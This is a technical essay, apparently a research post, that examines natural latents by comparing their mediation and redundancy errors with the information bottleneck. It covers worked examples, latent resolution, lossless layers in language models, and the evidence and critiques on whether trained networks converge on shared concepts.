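I(X₁;X₂) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The last term is the mediation error, the vertical distance from Λ up to I(X₁;X₂), which is the maximum height for any function of X₁.

The pair of five-bit strings whose first two bits agree has a ceiling of 2 bits:

| Latent | Position | Below the diagonal (redundancy error) | Below the ceiling (mediation error) |
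|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| The first shared bit | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both shared bits | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| All of X₁ | (5, 2) | 3 | 0 |

An exact natural latent has neither error, so it sits at the corner where the diagonal meets the ceiling.

The bottleneck objective also has a simple meaning here. Writing r for the redundancy error and m for the mediation error,

I(X₁;Λ) − β I(Λ;X₂) = r + (β − 1)m − (β − 1) I(X₁;X₂).

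The last term depends only on the data, so minimizing the objective minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors, with equal weights at β = 2. Anyone who trains a bottleneck model to predict X₂ from X₁ is in effect already looking for an approximate natural latent.

If Λ contains randomness of its own, the distance below the diagonal is I(Λ;X₁|X₂), which is the looser redundancy error of a stochastic natural latent. Reading off the stricter error requires H(Λ) on the horizontal axis, as in Strouse and Schwab's deterministic information bottleneck, a variant that Kolchinsky and colleagues discuss.

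The post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* contains a closely related derivation for any number of observables. For a given entropy H(Λ), both errors are smallest when the sum of the terms I(Xᵢ;Λ) is largest, and the choice of H(Λ) sets the trade-off between them. When Λ is a function of X₁, the sum is H(Λ) + I(Λ;X₂), so maximizing it at fixed H(Λ) means finding the highest point in the information plane at a given horizontal position. Points on the bottleneck curve are also the highest at their horizontal positions.

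### When the target is a label

When the target is a label Y that the input determines, as in most image classification, the ceiling is H(Y) and the label itself lies at the corner. The natural latent between a photograph and the label "dog" is therefore just the label. It includes nothing about fur or ears, even if they help predict the label. A more interesting natural latent requires two rich observables, such as two parts of the same photograph.

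Kolchinsky and colleagues gave three caveats about deterministic labels. All three also apply whenever an exact natural latent exists, because they follow from the shape of the bottleneck curve, which is the same in both cases.

Varying β doesn't trace out the curve, because the weighted sum is smallest at the corner where both errors are zero, whatever the weights. Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST with a network that had a noisy hidden layer of two neurons. The ordinary objective produced only an uncompressed layer with about 11.5 bits about the input, a layer with one tight cluster per digit, and a constant layer. In theory the network should switch to the constant layer at β = 1, but it switched at about 2.2, which they attribute to the details of the optimization. Penalizing the square of I(X;T) instead gave them solutions in between. This limitation helps with natural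 latents, because the corner is the goal and the exact choice of β matters little.

The curve also contains uninteresting solutions. One of the in-between networks sorted the digits into three clusters: the 1s, the 7s and everything else. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. Since the ten digits are about equally common, there are 45 ways to single out two of them, and all 45 carry about 0.92 bits. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a grouping of similar classes from an arbitrary grouping with the same cluster sizes.

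Natural latents have the same problem below the corner. In the five-bit strings, the first and second shared bits both lie at (1,1), yet knowing one gives no information about the other. This is consistent with the translation theorem, which in this case guarantees only that at most 1 bit will be missing. The errors identify a unique concept exactly only at the corner, and approximately only when both errors are small compared with the information the concept carries.

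The curve also includes representations that show the full answer with some probability and a blank otherwise. The strict redundancy condition penalizes these, because one can't tell from X₂ whether a blank appeared. Lorell's *Redux* (August 2026) announced the machine-checked proof about stochastic and deterministic latents, and a comment under it by the language model Claude Opus 5 uses such blanks to refute a stronger version of the conjecture. In the comment's example, X₁ is a fair bit, X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, and a stochastic latent shows X₁ 1% of the time and a blank otherwise. This latent has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits and mediates very slightly better than a constant. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as much. The proved version avoids the problem by comparing the sums of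 the errors.

The remaining caveat is that the layers of a perfect classifier can differ in compression but not in prediction. Similarly, if a late layer has no mediation error, neither does any earlier layer, so these layers can differ only in redundancy.

Exact corners in the bottleneck curve are rare when data are noisy. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a lemma that the curve bends smoothly if every target value has a nonzero probability given any input. This matches Wentworth and Lorell's remark that zero probabilities are "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents.

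### Layers that lose nothing

The true I(X;T) was useless for studying the 2017 tanh network because its layers keep the whole input for almost all weights. Lossless layers are also a problem for natural latents. X₁ is always a mediator between itself and X₂, so any layer that determines X₁ is also a mediator. The translation theorem then implies that the layer determines every natural latent between X₁ and X₂. This argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights.

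Large language models are lossless in the same sense. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for the final state of the last token, from which a model predicts the next one. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They showed that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. They also proved that, with probability one, steps of gradient descent don't move random starting weights into the set where the distance is zero, so trained models are lossless too. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU.

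This also held in tests on real models, whose numbers have finite precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided in any layer of any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave about 343 billion pairs for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Again, no two states coincided. In the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest distance between the states of two prompts was 0.62, and only a distance below a millionth would have counted as a collision. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced no collisions either.

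Now let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a prompt. If they have a natural latent, perhaps the language or subject of the text, the final state determines it even before training. We therefore can't use the theorem alone to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Computing the mediation and redundancy errors for the entire layer doesn't distinguish them either. For example, a lossless layer that receives Carol's first 1,000 coin flips has no mediation error and a redundancy error of about 722 bits, and neither number changes during training.

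The theorem also doesn't address how easy a latent is to read out. A layer can fully determine a variable that is impractical to recover from it. SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, reconstructs a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the model produces the observed state. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the states of GPT-2 Small, in about 28 seconds per prompt. But SIPIT uses the states at all positions in a layer. The last state alone also determines the prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

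Any invertible scrambling of a natural latent has exactly the same errors as the original, so Amjad and Geiger's objection to the bottleneck's invariance applies here too.

One of their remedies is to fix a simple decision rule in advance and measure how much information remains after applying it. In their example, after a threshold at one half, the output of the network that interleaves two classes carries no information about the label, while the output of the orderly network still carries 1 bit. Researchers could do the same with natural latents by testing whether a simple readout of a layer, such as a weighted sum, recovers the latent. Training could then change the result, but the result would also depend on which readouts count as simple.

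I think lossless layers don't refute anything in Wentworth and Lorell's paper, because the theorem concerns latents in an agent's probabilistic model and nobody claimed that a layer's entire output was such a latent. The whole layer also fails the redundancy condition, since it contains far too much information. But applying the theorem to a network requires choosing which function of the activations is the latent, and the theorem gives no rule for that choice. The bottleneck theory similarly had to specify how its variable T related to the activations of a real layer, and its measurements failed at that step.

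### How finely to round a latent

Carol's coin shows how much the resolution of a latent matters. Let Λ be her estimate of the bias from the first 1,000 flips, rounded into equal cells. The table uses a normal approximation to Wentworth and Lorell's formula for the number of heads in one batch given the other:

| Number of cells | Content, H(Λ), in bits | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
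|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.8 | Under 0.05 |

With two cells, Λ is the median of the batch, and the approximation agrees with the 0.058 bits that Wentworth and Lorell calculated. (The redundancy errors are larger than those for the rounded bias itself, because here both batches have sampling error.)

Most of the redundancy error in the coarser latents comes from estimates close to a boundary between cells. Given the second batch, the estimate from the first has a standard deviation of about 0.022 when the coin is nearly fair. If the second batch's estimate is within a few hundredths of a boundary, the first estimate could often be on either side. With 100 cells, each cell is narrower than the typical standard deviation, so the first estimate could usually be in any of several cells.

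The redundancy error for a coin's bias therefore depends heavily on the chosen cell width, as does the measured I(X;T) for a tanh neuron. In the one-neuron tanh model, each tenfold increase in bins eventually added 3.3 bits of apparent information about the input. Going from 10 to 100 cells for the coin's bias likewise adds 3.3 bits of content.

However, only 1 of the 3.3 extra bits is information about the second batch. The other 2.3 or so increase the redundancy error. If Carol keeps the exact number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, her latent still carries only 3.9 bits about the second batch, and the redundancy error reaches 6.1 bits. The 3.9-bit ceiling depends on the data, not on the size of the cells. In the bottleneck experiments, a finer grid gave a higher I(X;T), which didn't show whether the extra detail mattered.

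Wentworth and Lorell knew that resolution matters. Their 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says that the bias of a die is a natural latent "to reasonable precision". An example appears in the discussion under *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), which offered a prize for a proof about stochastic and deterministic latents. Someone draws one of 32 coins, whose biases rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, and tosses it 200 times, then 200 more. A five-bit label identifies the coin. By a normal approximation, 200 tosses leave about 1.7 of the five bits undetermined, so the full label fails redundancy. The label's first bit alone does much better on redundancy but mediates poorly. According to one reply in the thread, dropping the lower-order bits trades one error for the other. According to another, a million tosses would come close to the exact case.

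The natural reply is that resolution is part of the latent's definition. The bias to one decimal place and the bias to two decimal places are different variables, each with its own errors, and one can be a good natural latent while the other is not. This is much better than the 2017 experiment, which used bins only to measure the layer but made claims about the unrounded layer. Still, a statement such as "the bias is a natural latent" is incomplete without a precision.

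Two agents can also choose the same precision but put the cell boundaries in different places. Suppose Alice puts hers at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and Bob puts his at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. If both round the same estimate, knowing Bob's cell usually leaves two equally likely options for Alice's, so his latent lacks on average 0.9 of the 3.3 bits in hers. The algebra behind the translation theorem bounds this loss at about 1.4 bits, the sum of Bob's mediation error and Alice's redundancy error. The translation is therefore rough even though the loss is within the bound.

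Minimizing the weighted sum of the errors can determine the resolution. At β = 2, the best number of equal cells is about 16, with a total error of 1.3 bits. At β = 1.2, which puts much less weight on mediation, the best number is about 5. The arbitrary choice of a cell width then becomes a choice of how much weight to give one error relative to the other, which is easier to justify because it can depend on what the latent is for.

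Rounding also adds little error here. The best rounding's total error is only about a third higher than the stochastic error of the exact bias, far below the proved factor of 96. According to the discussion of *Redux*, the factor is at least 1.948 for some distributions.

### Which parts, and how large?

The translation theorem requires two agents who agree on how to divide their observations. A different division can change the natural latent completely. For example, the two five-bit strings can be joined into one ten-bit string. Splitting it down the middle gives a natural latent of 2 bits. If one part instead gets both copies of the first shared bit, while the second shared bit still has a copy in each part, the natural latent shrinks to 1 bit. If one part gets both copies of both shared bits, the two parts are independent and the natural latent is just a constant.

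In the 2017 task, all 4,096 input patterns were equally likely, so the 12 bits were independent. If the bits are divided into any two groups, the groups share no information, and the only natural latent between them is a constant. The label the network learned is therefore not a natural latent of the input's parts. It becomes approximately natural only if it is included as one of the observables. A network can learn a useful and quite abstract variable, in this case one based on the symmetries of a sphere, that the theory of natural latents doesn't pick out from the input.

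The errors also depend on the size of the parts. If Carol's batches grow from 1,000 to 100,000 flips, the redundancy error of the ten-cell latent falls from 0.44 to 0.04 bits. But the mediation error rises from 1.0 to 3.9 bits, because the larger batches determine the bias more precisely and so share information that ten cells can't express. Measured compression similarly depended on the number of neurons in a layer, but here the change is real, since the larger batches do share more information.

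A different problem arises when researchers have samples but not the distribution. In bottleneck studies of image classifiers, the ceiling is at most the entropy of ten labels. For natural latents, X₂ can be as large as X₁, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. Suppose someone collects 10,000 pairs of observations and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If no value of X₁ or X₂ occurs twice, each half of a pair identifies the other. The pair's serial number then appears to be an exact natural latent containing 13.3 bits, even if X₁ and X₂ are independent. Kolchinsky and colleagues noted a milder form of this effect, in which the labels look like a deterministic function of the inputs whenever no training input repeats.

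Small error estimates from sparse data are very weak evidence that the true errors are small. Too few samples can make the errors for a natural latent look small, which is the result a researcher hopes to find, whereas in the bottleneck experiments they capped the estimate of I(X;T).

A model that fits the data well may still give the wrong errors. Kolchinsky and colleagues use a standard bound in their analysis of nearly deterministic labels. If the probabilities of k outcomes differ between two distributions by a total of δ, where δ is at most one half, their entropies differ by at most δ log₂(k/δ) bits. With δ = 0.002, this is a negligible 0.025 bits for ten classes but about 2,000 bits for strings of a million bits. Alice and Bob's models, which disagree over whether two such strings are identical, differ by the same δ, and their redundancy errors differ by about 1,000 bits. Small differences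 between models are therefore harmless for labels but can matter a great deal for the rich observables that make natural latents interesting. In 2024, Wentworth offered a partial remedy, a latent built by resampling each part of the data given the others. This latent changes little when the distribution changes little, though he called his general bound mediocre.

The strongest defence against these objections is that the errors are explicit. Once two agents have specified their parts and their distribution, the mediation and redundancy errors have definite values, and the theorem uses them to bound what translation can lose. If a split is bad or a batch is too small, the best available latent will have large errors or almost no content. Carol can calculate her errors from a formula, without estimating from samples. The bottleneck theory of deep learning had no comparable bound connecting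 the error in a binned I(X;T) to its claims about training.

The agents also don't need to check every possible division. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out that two or three parts that each determine the latent are enough to establish that two agents' latents match. A researcher could test the same candidate on several choices of parts and report the errors for each. For example, small errors across many pairs of distant image patches would be much more convincing than small errors on a single pair.

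This defence is sound for a known distribution. For a trained network, researchers usually know the distribution only through samples, and the candidate latent depends on the choice of readout. The guarantee then covers translation between the modelled latents, but the claim that the network uses one of them needs separate measurements.

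## Evidence that trained networks learn natural latents

No published experiment seems to have estimated the mediation and redundancy errors of a variable inside a trained network, or searched a network's activations for natural latents, though a small experiment in a blog post would be easy to miss. A supporter of the programme wrote in *Gaussian Natural Latents* that a mature theory would have theorems that lead to predictions, which lead to experiments, but that this "mostly hasn't happened yet".

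In 2022, Wentworth ran experiments that he described as relatively simple checks on MNIST networks. They concerned an earlier definition of an abstraction as the information about one part of a system that is still relevant far away.

Tools exist for each of the two conditions. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate from samples what two variables share and separate it from what is unique to each, which is close to measuring redundancy. A reader of *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* pointed to CorEx, which looks for latents that minimize mediation error. To test a network, a researcher would still have to choose a function of its activations as the latent and apply both conditions to it.

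### How small could the errors be?

A test also needs a standard for what counts as a small error. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* takes this standard from two older measures. Gács–Körner common information (1973) is the entropy of the largest variable that either observable alone determines. Wyner common information (1975) is the least information that a latent must carry about the observables to mediate exactly between them. Mutual information lies between the two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

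They seldom are. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the three values are 0, 0.53 and 0.87 bits. The gaps force errors on any latent, as an identity in *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* makes clear:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error in the looser, stochastic sense, and the last term is the mediation error. A latent that mediates exactly between the noisy bits has zero mediation error, so its total redundancy error is at least 0.87 − 0.53 = 0.34 bits.

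When both observables are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the limits have exact formulas. With perfect mediation, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ). If some mediation error is acceptable, the worst of the three errors can be as low as ½ log₂((1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)), but no lower:

| Correlation | Shared information (bits) | Redundancy error with perfect mediation (bits) | Lowest possible worst error (bits) |
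|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

An error of 0.2 bits would therefore be nearly perfect for two closely matched observables but unimpressive for two weakly related ones, since a constant does about as well there.

The same series of posts makes a prediction that its author thinks researchers could test on networks. Suppose two observers share several independent features, some more strongly correlated than others. The best latent for a given mediation error includes only the features above a certain correlation. As the observers move apart and the correlations weaken, the shared concept should lose whole features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. For example, with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a permitted mediation error of 0.32 bits, the best latent includes two features. If distance reduces every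 correlation by 40%, it includes only one.

This would be a poor test of natural latents in particular, because the information bottleneck predicts much the same thing. For normally distributed variables, a feature with correlation ρ enters the optimal bottleneck representation only when β exceeds 1/ρ². The three features in the example enter at β = 1.2, 2.8 and 11.1. A network that gained or lost features one at a time would fit both theories. The author acknowledges that the real world is not even approximately normally distributed.

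### Interpretable features, merged models and similar representations

Wentworth and Lorell rely on indirect evidence. Besides human language, they cite human-interpretable features in neural networks, the success of grafting and merging models, and a study of similar representations in different networks. From this evidence they conclude that concepts converge by default, at least to a large extent.

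Interpretable features show that networks often represent things people have words for, but a feature can be interpretable without being a natural latent. A neuron that detects one rare name in a text is easy to interpret, but if the name occurs only once, it may be impossible to infer from the rest of the text, in which case the feature fails the redundancy condition. Someone would have to check whether interpretable features satisfy the two conditions more often than uninterpretable ones do.

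Model merging is weaker evidence than it seems. The article that Wentworth and Lorell cite is about combining fine-tuned language models, which usually start from the same pretrained weights, so their internal similarity may come from those shared weights. Simply averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually works badly, because there is no reason for the fifth neuron in one to have the same function as the fifth neuron in the other. Grafting layers between independently trained networks is a better test, but a successful graft shows only that the later layers can use the earlier layers' outputs.

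*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks with different objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues tested whether inputs that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in another's. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether that score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

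Their measure also depends on the geometry of the representations. Scrambling a layer invertibly changes which inputs are neighbours, but it doesn't change the mediation or redundancy errors. Two networks could therefore share a natural latent and still score badly, or score well because they both keep the same irrelevant details.

Other evidence on convergence is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) reviews the programme and related research. As evidence for convergence, it lists image networks that develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Against convergence, it cites a 2014 study that found some features in only one of several networks, and a 2019 study in which training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently. Chan and two other researchers had also trained small networks on problems from group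 theory. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

More recent work does not settle the matter. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) cites earlier findings that networks of different sizes and architectures learn very similar representations, even when trained on data from different sources. It proposes that a network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data.

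*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers trained small residual networks on pictures of coloured shapes. Shape and colour were the relevant variables, while size, orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. They measured how abstractly the networks represented shape and colour, using a geometric definition of abstraction that does not involve mediation or redundancy. Across 20 random seeds, the last layer was less abstract when the initial weights were larger, and more abstract in deeper networks. The data were the same throughout, so how a network represents a variable depends on more than the structure of the data.

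### Shared data and shared architecture

Similar training could be a simpler explanation for similar representations. Most networks have similar architectures and learn by gradient descent from photographs, text and code that people made, at a human scale and with human instruments. Some of the clearest examples of convergence are edge and curve detectors in image networks, which are efficient ways to encode small patches of almost any photograph. Convergence on edges is weak evidence that networks also represent dogs similarly, and even weaker evidence that they would converge on subjects people have never photographed or described.

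The translation theorem assumes that two agents make the same predictions, and training on the same data is the obvious way to meet that assumption, so shared data is not exactly a rival explanation. But it would undermine the stronger claim that the concepts reflect the world rather than a particular dataset. Shared architecture is a bigger problem for the theory, because it could make networks agree on variables that are not natural latents.

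In the 2017 experiment, all 50 networks learned to predict the same label and followed similar paths through the information plane, although the only natural latent between separate groups of input bits was a constant. The networks converged because the loss function rewarded the same answer in each. To support the claim that trained networks learn natural latents, researchers would have to show that networks agree more about natural latents than about other variables equally useful for the task.

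Even then, they would need to explain which natural latents a network learns. Robert Adragna points out that a dataset may contain an enormous number of them. "Dog" is a natural latent over a collection of dogs, but the three-legged grey dogs in it share further properties, so they have a natural latent of their own. A collection of only 20 dogs has over a million subsets. The theorem makes exact natural latents unique only once the observables are fixed, so it does not by itself predict which concepts two networks will share.

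### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

Jenner, Lang and Chan made several of these points before the current theorem existed. Wentworth answered them in the comments and conceded a good deal:

| Criticism | Wentworth's reply in 2023 | The 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| There were no major experiments | He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, not to build a defensible case | No experiment |
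| The theorems ignore how a system encodes its abstractions | He agreed, and was working mainly on this | Proves that a translation exists, not that it is easy to compute |
| The definitions depend on the choice of variables | Physical locality strongly favours some choices | Assumes that the agents agree on a choice |
| The theorems concern infinite limits | He agreed | Gives bounds for finite errors |
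| Claims and proofs are imprecise | Formalizing too early can mean formalizing the wrong thing | States and proves its theorems precisely |
| No theorem shows that learning systems converge | He basically agreed | Gives two informal arguments |

Jenner and colleagues illustrated the encoding problem with a one-way permutation, an invertible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, yet someone with only the output can't use that information. If two systems' concepts were related this way, they would count as the same concept in information theory, but no interpretability researcher would recognize one in the other. The objection still applies in full, since Wentworth and Lorell guarantee only that one latent is a function of the other.

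Jenner and colleagues illustrate how redundancy can depend on the choice of variables with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth replied that it makes no sense to mix the states of patches of space that are far apart, and that re-describing a single patch is harmless. This is reasonable for pixels or chunks of gas. Jenner and colleagues were less convinced, because descriptions by centre of mass are ordinary in physics. It is also unclear what locality would mean for the neurons in a fully connected layer.

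The new theorem best answers the complaint about infinite limits. Jenner and colleagues had objected that abstractions matter at intermediate distances. For example, a gear's rotation is relevant to someone a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy. The new theorem needs no limit, only two specified observables and two finite errors. Wentworth admitted in the 2023 discussion that finite cases had turned out harder than he expected.

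Greater precision has also helped as the critics predicted. They argued that a single counterexample can refute a formal claim, whereas a vague one has too many versions to refute. Harwood and Gillen later found a counterexample to a step in the proof about stochastic and deterministic latents.

The two sides disagreed about when to run experiments. Wentworth had called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he seemed optimistic about testing it soon. Jenner and colleagues worried that no major test had followed almost two years after he announced the project. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether systems share concepts. Wentworth replied that he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing for the details he had yet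 to work out.

The worry is legitimate, since Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's binned estimate did not measure the information that their theory was about. But other people found the mistake because they could repeat the published measurement with ReLU neurons and different bins. Waiting for a complete theory avoids misleading results, but it also keeps researchers from learning which assumptions fail in practice. By 2025 the theory of natural latents had explicit error terms and proved bounds, so this reason for waiting was weaker than in 2023, at least for small systems with a known distribution.

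In a discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth wrote that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. He planned to work out the core of a theory of agency first and put it into practice afterwards. The lack of network experiments is therefore partly a choice, and we can infer little from it about how such experiments would turn out.

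### Comparisons with the information bottleneck

Jenner and colleagues considered the programme's definition of abstractions as redundant information quite similar in motivation to the deterministic information bottleneck, which penalizes the entropy of the representation.

A LessWrong commenter went further and proposed the bottleneck as the answer to what makes an ontology (the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world) natural. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 if someone shifts it or lengthens its leg slightly. The commenter argued that a good concept of "seven" leaves out such variation and keeps what identifies the digit, which is what the bottleneck objective rewards. The parameter β sets how much variation to ignore. The commenter later called the bottleneck a way to find natural ontologies, not an explanation of how they arise.

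Another commenter objected with the example of a row of coins in which a law of physics turns over a random, even number of coins at each step. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, but this parity is not a natural latent over the individual coins. Knowing all the coins but one gives no information about the parity, so redundancy fails. Given the parity, those same coins determine the last one, so mediation fails too.

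Both commenters had a point, because they were dividing the system differently. Suppose the observables are the whole row of coins before and after a step, and the step is equally likely to turn over any set containing an even number of coins. Each row then determines the parity, and the rows are independent given the parity, so parity is an exact natural latent. With the earlier row as input and the later row as target, the bottleneck also selects parity for any β above 1.

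These comparisons concern the mathematics and aims of the two theories. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor the commenters argued that the bottleneck theory's record in deep learning is a warning for natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects natural latents to the work of Gács, Körner and Wyner instead.

### The algorithmic version

Natural latents also have a version in algorithmic information theory that uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, instead of entropy. Kolmogorov complexity applies to individual strings, so this version needs no probability distribution. Roughly, a latent for two strings is redundant if a short program can compute it from either one, and it mediates if, given the latent, describing the strings together takes no less than describing them separately.

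A reviewer on LessWrong took this as a sign that the concept is useful for the foundations of agency, and not merely a by-product of thinking in terms of Bayesian networks, the diagrams of probabilistic dependence that Wentworth and Lorell use in their proofs. An idea that works in two formal settings is less likely to depend on the details of either. The new version also avoids some practical objections, since nobody has to estimate a distribution from too few samples. Wentworth said it tolerates slight disagreements between agents, which can ruin a natural latent in the original version. A commenter replied that it seems to do so by letting both agents observe the same data.

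Linear inequalities that hold for entropies also hold for Kolmogorov complexities, up to small logarithmic terms. The bound on how well a mediator determines a redundant variable is such an inequality, so it must also have a version for Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic version confirms that the theorem is robust, but provides no evidence that learning systems use natural latents.

The reviewer also wanted rigorous examples and suggested running a complicated program on several long random inputs and treating the program as the latent behind the outputs. The example needs a further condition. A program could copy its input unchanged except for one special input, for which it prints a long secret message. This program is complicated, but its outputs on random inputs almost never reveal anything about the message, so redundancy fails.

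The reviewer also objected that real categories depend partly on what an agent cares about, which neither version captures. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the algorithmic errors would be even harder to measure in a trained network than the original ones.
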